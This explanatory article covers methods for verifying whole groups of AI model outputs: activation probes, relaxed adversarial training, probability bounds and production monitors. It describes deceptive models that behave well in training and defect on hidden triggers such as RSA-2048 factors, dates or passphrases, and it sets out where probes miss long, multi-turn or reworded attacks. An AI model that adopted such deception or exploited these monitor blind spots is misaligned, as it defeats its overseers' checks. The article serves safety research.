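# Verifying groups of AI model outputs instead of single outputs: methods that use internal representations, and their limits

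## What does it mean to verify a group of outputs, and why not check each one?

Verifying a language model's output means establishing that it has, or lacks, a stated property. For example, someone might read a chatbot's answer and confirm that it contains no instructions for hurting people. Developers usually want to know whether the model would give such instructions to anyone, in any wording, at any point in a conversation. Reading answers one at a time cannot settle that, because the model will never produce most of the answers it could give. Researchers therefore look for checks that cover a group of outputs, meaning a set of possible outputs that share a property, such as describing violence or following from the same opening words.

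Any such check needs an exact statement of the property, which researchers call the specification. It also needs, at least in principle, an oracle, which is a procedure that takes one output and decides whether it meets the specification. An oracle may be a search for a forbidden word, a second model that grades answers, or a human expert. Verifying a group means supporting a claim about what the oracle would decide for outputs in the group that nobody has checked with it.

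### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed and, in many current models, has 100,000 entries or more. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. One such computation is called a forward pass. A sampling program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

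It follows that a prompt does not have one answer. It has a distribution over answers, and Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a system for bounding a model's behaviour on a given prompt, write the probability of any one answer as the product of its steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer in order. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole answer has probability 0.01, and a user who asks the same question a hundred times should expect to see it about once.

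In a forward pass, the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which produces an updated list for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does this in two steps. An attention step mixes information from the lists of earlier tokens into the list of the current one, and a second step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers, so it produces 3,200 lists, or about 13 million numbers, for a text of 100 tokens.

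An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. Method names often use the word "latent" instead. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so researchers call the set of all possible activations at a layer activation space, or latent space.

Activations matter for verification because they carry information about meaning as well as spelling. The word "bank" starts out as the same list of numbers in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan. After a few attention steps the two lists differ, because each now includes information from the surrounding words. A representation is the pattern in activations by which a model encodes a concept, and researchers hope that a concept such as violence produces a recognisable pattern whatever words express it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) rely on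 this in the last layer of a text classifier, where inputs with similar meanings tend to lie close together. This tendency is empirical and can be weak. When they drew a single box around the activations of known toxic texts in a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, it contained the activations of only 23% of the toxic texts they had held back for testing.

### The number of possible answers

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers, each about a short paragraph long, to a single prompt. Nearly all of them are gibberish to which the model assigns almost no probability, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, 10¹⁰⁰ answers would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible prompts multiplies the total again. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk on stress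 tests for models, Casper (2024) described the space of inputs as "beyond hyper-astronomically large" and ruled out assuring safety by listing every input.

Actual use covers a tiny fraction of this space but still produces more text than people can read. Google reported in *I/O 2026* (2026) that its products process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. Some of those tokens are in prompts, but if they were all in 100-token answers, there would be 32 trillion answers. Google also reported 19 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces that other firms use to access its models, and AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* gives a later figure of 32 billion.

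Automated systems do most of the checking of AI agents inside Anthropic, and people review few cases. The company published figures in September 2026, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises. About 30,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks of many steps, were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened every action before execution. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. A separate system examined agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at the company.

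A machine can check each output a model produces, and Anthropic uses a monitor that does this. But the company then has to know how the monitor will perform on actions that no person will look at, which is already a claim about a group of outputs.

### Rare failures and outputs that reviewers cannot judge

A modest sample of outputs often misses a model's worst behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose one query in a million leads a model to give instructions for violence. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of finding even one case, but a service with a billion queries a day would give out such instructions about a thousand times daily.

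Chance also affects how a model responds to a single query. Jones and colleagues found that many queries that nearly always produce a refusal have a small probability of producing the harmful answer. If that probability is 0.5%, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a pass, but someone who asks 500 times has about a 92% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

People who want the instructions also look for prompts that work, rather than sampling at random. In 2024, Gray Swan AI released Cygnet, a model Casper considered highly robust. He recounts that red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) needed about a day to extract instructions for Molotov cocktails with simple prompts. A successful attack shows that a failure exists, but as Kezins and colleagues point out, unsuccessful attacks show only that the ones people tried did not work.

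Even if a reviewer saw every output, they might not be able to judge each one. It can take a specialist to tell whether a set of instructions would work, and automated checks are crude. In one of their measurements, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful to an attacker if a certain keyword appeared anywhere in it. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no procedure can decide in every case whether a piece of code is secure. Every evaluation therefore substitutes some property that can be checked. Harm may also come from a combination of outputs that are harmless individually, such as answers to one question about a building's entrances and another about its opening hours. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring is partly meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

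Checking outputs in groups helps when there are too many to check one by one, or when failures are rare. It helps much less when outputs are hard to judge, because a group check inherits the errors of whatever is used to judge the outputs. Methods that use activations might get around this problem, since a model may encode that a text is harmful even when a reader would miss it. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this reliably.

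### Three ways to form a group

One way to group outputs is by the situation that produces them. The group might contain everything a model would answer when a user claims to be a novelist and asks for a workable method of attack. This description covers an enormous number of concrete prompts, and in some proposals the checking method takes the description itself as a pseudo-input in place of any particular prompt. More practically, Jones and colleagues gave a model a one-line instruction to write queries that would elicit the recipe for a named dangerous substance, and drew 100,000 queries from it. Their group is whatever that instruction tends to produce. Their forecasts also depend on the assumption that real attackers write similar queries.

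Outputs can also be grouped by their internal representations. A group then contains every text whose activations show a certain pattern, so instructions for violence in Turkish, in verse or in a film script would all count if the model encodes them alike. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, can identify such a group by scoring each activation. Kezins and colleagues instead enclose the activations of known harmful texts in a geometric region and treat that region as the definition of harm. They acknowledge that too large a region includes harmless texts and too small a region misses harmful ones.

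A third kind of group, defined much more precisely, consists of answers to the same prompt that share their opening words. For example, a group might contain every answer that begins with the same five tokens. If answers run to 100 tokens, this group has 10⁴⁷⁵ members, but five forward passes are enough to compute its total probability exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of the five opening tokens. Groups with different five-token openings never overlap, and together they include every answer of at least five tokens. These properties let Wadhwa and colleagues reason about answers that the model has not produced.

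The drawback of grouping outputs by their opening words is that the rest of each output can differ. An answer that begins with a refusal can still give the instructions it refused to give. Membership in these groups is exact, but grouping by representation aims for more uniform content, at the risk of misjudging which outputs belong. A group defined by opening words is also tied to one prompt, unlike groups formed in the other two ways.

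### Four strengths of claim

A method can establish a weak or strong claim about a group of outputs. The table gives an example of each kind of claim, with instructions for violence as the subject and invented figures.

| Kind of claim | The claim for instructions for violence | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags members of the group | The monitor flags 95% of answers that contain such instructions, and 1% of harmless answers | The model still writes the instructions, and one answer in twenty that contains them passes unflagged |
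| Training makes members less likely | Known attacks obtained the instructions in 40% of attempts before training and in 2% afterwards | A new kind of attack succeeds far more often |
| A statistical bound limits their frequency | With 95% confidence, fewer than one in 10,000 queries from a given source obtains the instructions | Queries from another source do worse, or the sample was unlucky and the bound is false |
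| A proof excludes them | No activation in a given region, built from texts with such instructions, gets past the filter | Texts with such instructions produce activations outside the region |

The most important thing to know about a monitor is what share of harmful cases it misses, which is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic's figure of one in 47,000 is how often the online monitor intervened, and we can't calculate from it how many harmful actions went through. It does limit how high the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, could have been. A rate of 1%, respectable in many laboratory tests, would have meant about ten million wrongly blocked actions among a billion.

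Unlike monitoring, training changes the model itself. Casper compares it with structural engineering, where a building may have to withstand five times its expected load. Similarly, in latent adversarial training, developers disturb the model's activations directly and train it to behave well regardless. He describes two aims: to shrink the gap between the failures developers find and the ones they don't foresee, and to estimate the size of that gap. Training addresses the first aim, but a lower success rate for known attacks doesn't measure how much of the gap remains.

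A certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound with stated confidence, that a property holds for every member of a set or for a stated share of it. It therefore limits how many members can lack the property. A method is sound if its stated bounds are never wrong, given its assumptions. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues don't meet this standard, because they extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to a much larger deployment and can be too low or too high.

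The usual formula for turning a language model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. A model that samples from its full distribution can therefore, in principle, write any text, including instructions for violence, and no proof can rule that text out. Wadhwa and colleagues instead prove upper and lower limits on the probability that an answer satisfies the oracle. A proof can rule out an outcome when the system makes a yes-or-no decision, as a filter does when it compares a score with a threshold. Kezins and colleagues check whether every point in a region scores above the threshold, and their calculation produces either a proof that all do or a point that does not.

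Either result depends on the specification. If the oracle looks for a keyword, the proof doesn't cover instructions that avoid that keyword. A stronger claim also doesn't necessarily cover a larger group. Wadhwa and colleagues prove limits that hold for one prompt at a time, while the monitor at Anthropic screens every action of 30,000 agents but provides no guarantee about any of them.

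## Can a description of a situation stand in for every input that fits it?

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay, updated in 2019 as *Worst-case guarantees*, discusses how to keep a machine-learning system from ever failing catastrophically. Its approach applies directly to groups of outputs, because a tester could describe a kind of situation and work out how the model would behave in it without writing any prompt that fits the description. Hubinger (2019), in a post about research he did at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, turned this idea into a formula, looked for cases that might break it, and listed the conditions it would need to work.

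### Acceptable behaviour

Christiano's concern was that a powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure. Training normally improves a model's average performance, but a model with an excellent average can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) later made the same distinction between low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is what matters, and high-stakes settings, where developers have to avoid the worst failures. A chatbot that gives one user in a thousand a dull holiday plan is a low-stakes problem, but one that tells one user in a thousand how to carry out an attack is dangerous even if its average performance is excellent.

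No model will be free of mistakes, so Christiano concentrated on malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad, and set aside failures of competence. Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour must meet. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it. Second, requiring a model always to behave acceptably must not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes therefore count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. High average reward is a separate requirement because a model that refused every request would still be behaving acceptably.

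Hubinger expected developers to penalise unacceptable behaviour during ordinary training, but he thought the resulting guarantee weak because it concerns average behaviour and holds only while deployment inputs resemble training inputs. A model that plans internally may also have learned a goal that differs from the one training rewards, and may pursue it competently in new circumstances. Inner alignment, the term in his title, means that the two goals match. The most worrying possibility is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that training does not change its goal, then behaves differently in deployment. Hubinger calculated what a long run of clean trials would show if deployment were indistinguishable from training, but a deceptive model would try to detect differences between the two.

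### Descriptions in place of inputs

Adversarial training is the standard way to address rare failures. An adversary, either a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers train the model on those inputs. Christiano thought that failures would remain however long the search lasted. He supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 25th would take just over a year and the 35th more than a thousand years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a model in use would still fail on inputs that the adversary never found.

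Testing can't reach some other failures because nobody can write the input that would trigger them. For example, a tester can't reproduce a future situation in every detail. Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which relaxes the adversary's task by letting the adversary supply a pseudo-input instead of a concrete input. A pseudo-input is a description, such as "the user claims to be a novelist and asks for a workable method of attack". Formally, it is a test that every possible input either passes or fails.

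Christiano set two requirements for any scheme of this kind:

- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any permitted pseudo-input.
- If there is a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, it must be easy for the adversary to find one.

These requirements conflict because a wider choice of descriptions helps the adversary, but if the choice is too wide, no model can succeed. Christiano's scheme allows the description "an input that contains X" but not "a distribution over inputs that would cause the model to want to kill everyone", because the second already specifies the failure and even a very safe model would have no defence against it.

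In the simplest version of the training procedure, an overseer answers two questions about the model. Hubinger builds this overseer by amplification, which turns a model into a more capable system, for instance by letting a person consult the model while working on a question. The overseer first names a pseudo-input on which the model is particularly likely to act unacceptably. It then judges whether the model really is unacceptable on that pseudo-input, and if so, the model receives a penalty. The procedure doesn't require running the model on an input that fits the description.

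### From descriptions to a probability

A yes-or-no judgement treats a situation that will come up every day like one that will almost certainly never arise. It also needs a rule to exclude descriptions that already include the failure, and Hubinger doubted that such a rule would be natural to write. He therefore replaced the judgement with a probability.

Let U be the event that the model behaves unacceptably on an input drawn from deployment, and let D be the event that a particular description holds for that input. Every failure occurs either when D holds or when it doesn't, so

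P(U) = P(D) × P(U | D) + P(not D) × P(U | not D)

The last term can't be negative. Leaving it out gives a lower limit on the failure rate:

P(U) ≥ P(D) × P(U | D)

This is true of any description, so the closest estimate comes from the description with the largest product. That is Hubinger's approximation:

P(U) ≈ the maximum, over all permitted descriptions D, of P(D) × P(U | D)

The table works through three descriptions with invented figures.

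| Description | How often it holds | Unacceptable behaviour when it holds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user claims to be a novelist and asks for a workable method of attack | 1 in 10,000 inputs | 2% | 2 in a million |
| The request is in verse | 1 in 1,000 inputs | 0.05% | 0.5 in a million |
| The message contains a secret passphrase that someone has trained the model to obey | 1 in 100 million inputs | 100% | 0.01 in a million |

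The novelist has the largest product, so the estimate is two failures in a million inputs, and training would address that situation first. The passphrase always causes a failure but gets little weight because it rarely appears. Descriptions with the failure built in get little weight for the same reason, so the scheme no longer needs a rule against them. However, the weighting is only as accurate as the estimate of P(D). If the person who knows the passphrase decides to use it, the figure of one in 100 million could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

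Because the approximation drops a term that can't be negative, it never overstates the failure rate when the probabilities are correct, but it can badly understate the rate. If the three situations in the table never overlap, the true rate is at least 2.51 in a million. If there were a thousand separate situations, each contributing two failures in a million, the true rate would be one in 500, but the estimate would still be two in a million unless the adversary could combine many situations into one description.

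Hubinger wrote in a footnote that the approximation is exact if and only if some description fits all the inputs on which the model fails and no others. A commenter pointed out that such a description is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the only permitted description is true of every input, then P(D) is 1 and P(U | D) equals P(U), so their product is exactly P(U). The commenter instead required the description with the largest product to hold for every input on which the model fails. The derivation above gives the same condition, since the dropped term is zero when the model never fails outside the description.

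An exact formula may still be useless, because anyone who could estimate how often the model fails on "any input" would not need descriptions. Hubinger's version even permits the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which leaves all the difficulty in estimating that description's probability. He acknowledged that the difficulty has to be handled somewhere. He argued for keeping a separate adversary partly because developers can make it present a failure in a form that the overseer can easily check, and partly because they can train it by rewarding it for finding descriptions with a large product.

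### Conditions that are easy to recognise and infeasible to construct

An example that Hubinger credits to Christiano shows the advantage of descriptions most clearly. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody had published its two large prime factors when Hubinger wrote. Suppose a deceptive model behaves perfectly until its input contains those primes. The model can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048. An adversary could describe such an input without knowing the primes, but it would have to factor RSA-2048 to supply a concrete one. Adversarial training that needs concrete inputs would therefore almost certainly never trigger the failure. If someone published the factors years later, they might well appear in the model's input.

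The description "the input contains two whole numbers greater than one whose product is RSA-2048" covers every input that would trigger the model's failure, and writing it doesn't require knowing the factors. An overseer able to read the model's internal computations might find the multiplication, the comparison and the change of behaviour that follows a match. It could then give P(U | D) a high value without ever seeing a failure. Latent adversarial training, the later practical version of the idea, perturbs activations to try to produce the behaviour that such an input would cause.

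The same problem arises whenever a condition is much easier to recognise than to create. Hubinger also considers a model that misbehaves when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. With RSA-2048, the adversary can prove that a suitable input exists, because the number is known not to be prime. Nobody knows whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, so an adversary that had to show that some input fits its description couldn't use this one. The date is a more ordinary trigger. Much training text comes from the web and carries dates, so a year that never appears there is good evidence that training is over. Hubinger used the year 2030. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on estimating the chance of rare failures, used a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can easily type a date into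 a prompt, but it is harder to invent a year's worth of convincing news to go with it.

In all these cases the model already contains the check that will trigger the failure, so an overseer has something to find. Hubinger also describes models without such a check, which might be honest now but become deceptive if they had more time to think about their strategy or learned more about their situation. The overseer would then have to predict where a model's reasoning would lead in circumstances that neither of them has encountered. A description of those circumstances would still cover the failure, but the adversary would have much less information to help find it.

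### Verification with a stronger adversary

Christiano saw a close connection between adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for an input that makes a system behave badly, and verification, by which he meant finding a proof that no such input exists. The most direct proof would list every input with evidence that the system behaves well on it, but for a language model that list would be impossibly long. He suggested allowing the adversary more moves than it has in reality. If the stronger adversary can't succeed, the real one can't either, and the proof that the stronger one fails may be far shorter.

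Suppose a program scores a text by checking for 40 features and adding a fixed weight for each one it finds, and someone wants to prove that no text scores above 10. There are too many possible texts to check each one. But if we allow any combination of features, including combinations that no text could have, the highest possible score is the sum of the positive weights. If that sum is 9, a few additions are enough to prove the claim for every possible text.

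If they add up to 12, the result is inconclusive. The winning combination might need a text that is entirely in Turkish and also entirely in English, so the adversary would have won with an attack that doesn't exist. The extra moves therefore have to be chosen carefully, and the same tension exists between Christiano's two requirements for pseudo-inputs. He gave examples from several proof systems. In one, the adversary may propose a pseudodistribution, a mathematical object that passes some, but perhaps not all, of the tests that a real probability distribution over attacks would pass. Proofs about regions of activation space, like those of Kezins and colleagues, also strengthen the adversary, because a region can contain points that no text produces.

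### The missing specification

A short proof still needs a specification of what to prove, and Christiano conceded that the lack of one looked at first sight like an unfixable problem. He suggested using an overseer's judgement in place of a written specification. Developers could build a slow, careful model of the overseer and then verify that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. They could also start with a simple system that they trust and use verification at each step as they amplify it into a more capable one. His most speculative suggestion, which has no specification in the usual sense, was to extend a checker that recognises catastrophes so that it also judges the stronger adversary's moves, and then look for a move that the extended checker flags. He noted that failing to find one would have a subtle statistical meaning and would no longer be a certificate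 in the traditional sense. None of these suggestions satisfied him on its own.

A commenter on the essay thought the problem was decisive unless other methods could help, because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want from an AI system. The commenter thought that using verification only to carry a guarantee from one model to another might work in theory but would take a lot of resources. Most verification techniques rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer is slow. Somebody would also have to extend the overseer's judgements to all possible inputs from relatively few consultations.

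Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should only need somewhat more compute. The commenter suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that this ratio would increase in more complex environments. Christiano didn't think this was true in general, because the property might be easy to satisfy while the task itself took up almost all of the model's capacity. Verification might then add little to the total compute. The commenter agreed that the compute required was not a clear obstacle.

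This does not answer the more basic half of the objection. A proof that uses an overseer's judgement as its specification inherits the overseer's errors, as any group check does. Christiano's answer depends on making the overseer substantially more capable than the model it judges, which he hoped to do through amplification.

### An overseer that can see inside the model

Hubinger's formula also requires the overseer to estimate two quantities that nobody can measure directly. Estimating P(D) requires forecasting the world in which people will use the model, including details such as the chance that someone will factor RSA-2048. P(U | D) describes behaviour on inputs that may be impossible to produce, so the overseer can't rely on running the model to measure it. Hubinger gave some reasons for hope. The overseer needs to predict only whether the behaviour will be unacceptable, and only conditions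 that the model can detect should affect the answer. An overseer built by amplifying the model should also have all the model's information about those conditions.

He then set out the conditions for the scheme to succeed. When the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour below some limit, the true chance must be below it too. When the true chance is above the limit, there must be a description that would persuade the overseer of this, and the adversary must be able to find it without great difficulty. An overseer that distrusts every model by default makes the adversary's task fairly easy, because any part of the model that the overseer can't read is grounds for doubt. But there must also be a capable model, not too hard to find, that the overseer can confidently judge to be safe, and default distrust doesn't help with this. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition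 and thought it depended mainly on transparency, meaning how well an overseer can understand a model from its internals. He wrote that the approach has little chance of working if no adequate method of transparency exists.

An overseer made out of the model it oversees may also share that model's faults. Hubinger proposed using an earlier version that developers already trust, and checking often enough that the newer version can't become able to fool it between checks. A commenter worried that training against the overseer's verdict might produce a model that only looks acceptable and whose bad behaviour is harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but he hoped it would remain an ordinary overfitting problem, since the verdict only has to be reliable up to the point where a model would become deceptive. Christiano had been more cautious in 2018. He warned that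 after many rounds of training against the failures people could understand, the only ones left might be those they couldn't. He thought that unless developers were very confident in their methods, they should treat a catastrophic failure found in this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

No one has yet built such an overseer for a large language model. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan with the same structure, in which researchers would build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, make the estimator robust against adversaries, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The group's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) presented ways to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without running the network on concrete inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimates of probabilities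 too small for random sampling to measure in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one to four layers and input distributions with exact formal definitions, whereas a description such as "the user claims to be a novelist" has no such definition.

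## How well does a monitor on a model's activations detect a whole category of behaviour?

A developer can collect examples of a category that has no exact definition, such as "the user claims to be a novelist", and use them to train a probe. The probe can then test any text using activations that the model already computes. The examples take the place of a specification, and the group consists of the outputs that the probe scores as similar enough to them to flag. How closely this group matches the intended category depends largely on the choice of examples and the threshold for flagging.

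### From examples to an alarm

To build a probe, a developer first collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts, following a written description of what was permitted and forbidden.

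A probe can easily learn the wrong thing from its training examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for examples, it relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes. A probe trained on those examples might have done little more than spot the words. They therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write queries about each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

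The developer then runs each text through the model and records its activations, often at a single layer near the middle. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, gives each activation h a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list with as many numbers as the activation h, and w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The offset b is a single number. Suppose activations had only two entries, w was (2, −1) and b was −1. An activation of (3, 1) would then score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and an activation of (0.5, 2) would score 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a score s to a value between 0 and 1, which gives 0.98 and 0.12 for these two activations. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b, without changing the model, until the values are close to 1 for texts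 that show the behaviour and close to 0 for the rest.

A text has one activation for each token, so the probe also needs a rule for combining many scores into one. Four rules are common:

- **Mean.** The probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long text hardly affects the result.
- **Maximum.** The probe takes the highest score, so a single misleading word can cause a false alarm.
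- **Moving average.** The probe keeps a running value and, at each token, replaces it with the average of that value and the new score. After a run of zeros, one token that scores 1 raises the value to 0.5, and four in a row raise it to 0.94. The highest value reached is the score for the text.
- **Attention.** The probe takes a weighted average, and a second fitted direction determines how much each token counts.

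McKenzie and colleagues show how a probe's attention can lead it to misclassify a text. In one of their examples, the word "jammer" received a high score for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, they could score 10,000 harmless texts and choose a threshold that 100 of them exceed. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). When setting thresholds, they treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question as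 less than half as bad as a missed attack.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need so little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Anthropic, estimated that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. A developer can therefore run a probe on every token of every conversation.

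### Why one direction can cover many wordings

A linear probe with weight vector w and a threshold of zero divides activation space along a flat boundary perpendicular to w. If the probe scores one activation per text, it flags every text whose activation lies on the side that w points to. The flagged texts can be in any language or style, and almost all of them have never been written. This group will resemble the intended category if activations shift in roughly the same direction whenever the concept is present.

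Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gathered evidence that models represent many concepts in this way. Researchers had already been training linear probes for years, but Zou and colleagues proposed making representations, instead of individual neurons and the connections between them, the main object of study. To find the direction for a concept, they placed texts in a template that asked the model to consider how much of the concept each text contained. They recorded the activation at the last token, subtracted the activations of paired texts from one another, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They called this direction a reading vector. The procedure typically needed between 5 and 128 texts and no labels, apart from a few to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "more". (Its name, linear artificial tomography,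 has the same abbreviation as latent adversarial training, but the two methods are unrelated.)

Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When three sizes of the chat model Llama 2 chose the answer to which they assigned the highest probability, they were right 32.3% of the time on average. The researchers then chose answers using a reading vector for truthfulness, which they derived separately from an existing set of exam questions, from questions and answers written by a model, and from TruthfulQA's own sample questions. Average accuracy was 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7% respectively. The similar results suggest that the reading vector is related to truthfulness and not just to a quirk of one set of examples, though it still led to the wrong answer about 40% of the time.

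Zou and colleagues caution that accurate predictions show only a correlation between activations and a concept. To show that the direction influences the model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the activations and observe a change in behaviour. A monitor can work on a correlation alone, but only while the correlation holds in the texts it judges.

### Results on unfamiliar texts

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic examples generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six collections from other sources, including medical records and posts about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91. Language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, used as monitors,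 did about as well but needed roughly a million times as much computation.

AUROC takes every threshold into account, including many that would cause too many false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could serve as the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user.

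Some of the errors show that the probe still depended on individual words. It gave a high score to a text about someone using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and a low one once the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes text, because the training examples had used that kind of wording for harmless situations. GPT-4o's labels defined the category in both the training and test texts. Human annotators largely agreed with those labels, but where they didn't, matching the labels would show only that the probe had reproduced GPT-4o's judgement.

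Probes work much better when their training data includes examples from the setting where they will be used. Adding just 32 such examples to the synthetic training data improved the probes significantly, and with more examples they outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model prompted to do the same job. This is encouraging for common behaviour, but developers may have no real examples of the rare behaviour that worries them most.

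### Long prompts and other changes from the training data

Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes work on texts that differ from their training data. That data contained short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. They tested the probes on prompts that contained whole code repositories and a request for help with an attack. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares four of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to act as a monitor.

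| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
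| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The mean probe caught 86% of short attacks but fewer than 1% of long ones, largely because averaging over a long text dilutes the scores of a few harmful tokens. If 90 harmful tokens each score 5 and the other 900,000 score −1, the mean is −0.9994, almost exactly the score of a harmless text. Attention has a similar problem, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can together outweigh a few harmful ones even if each has very little weight.

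The probe that scores a text by its highest moving average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. A long text creates many chances for a false alarm because a single high value anywhere in it can decide the score. Kramár and colleagues selected a different design for further tests, which computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

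Developers can also include long prompts in the training data. An ordinary attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. However, training cost 22 times as much because the activations of such long prompts don't fit in the chips' memory.

Better ways of combining scores helped much less with other changes in the data. The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. When another Gemini model reworded short attacks, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. No design was best on every test. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed with Gemini, but they regard multi-turn conversations and deliberate evasion as unsolved. Monitors of this kind can miss behaviour when someone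 has optimised the inputs, or the model itself, against them.

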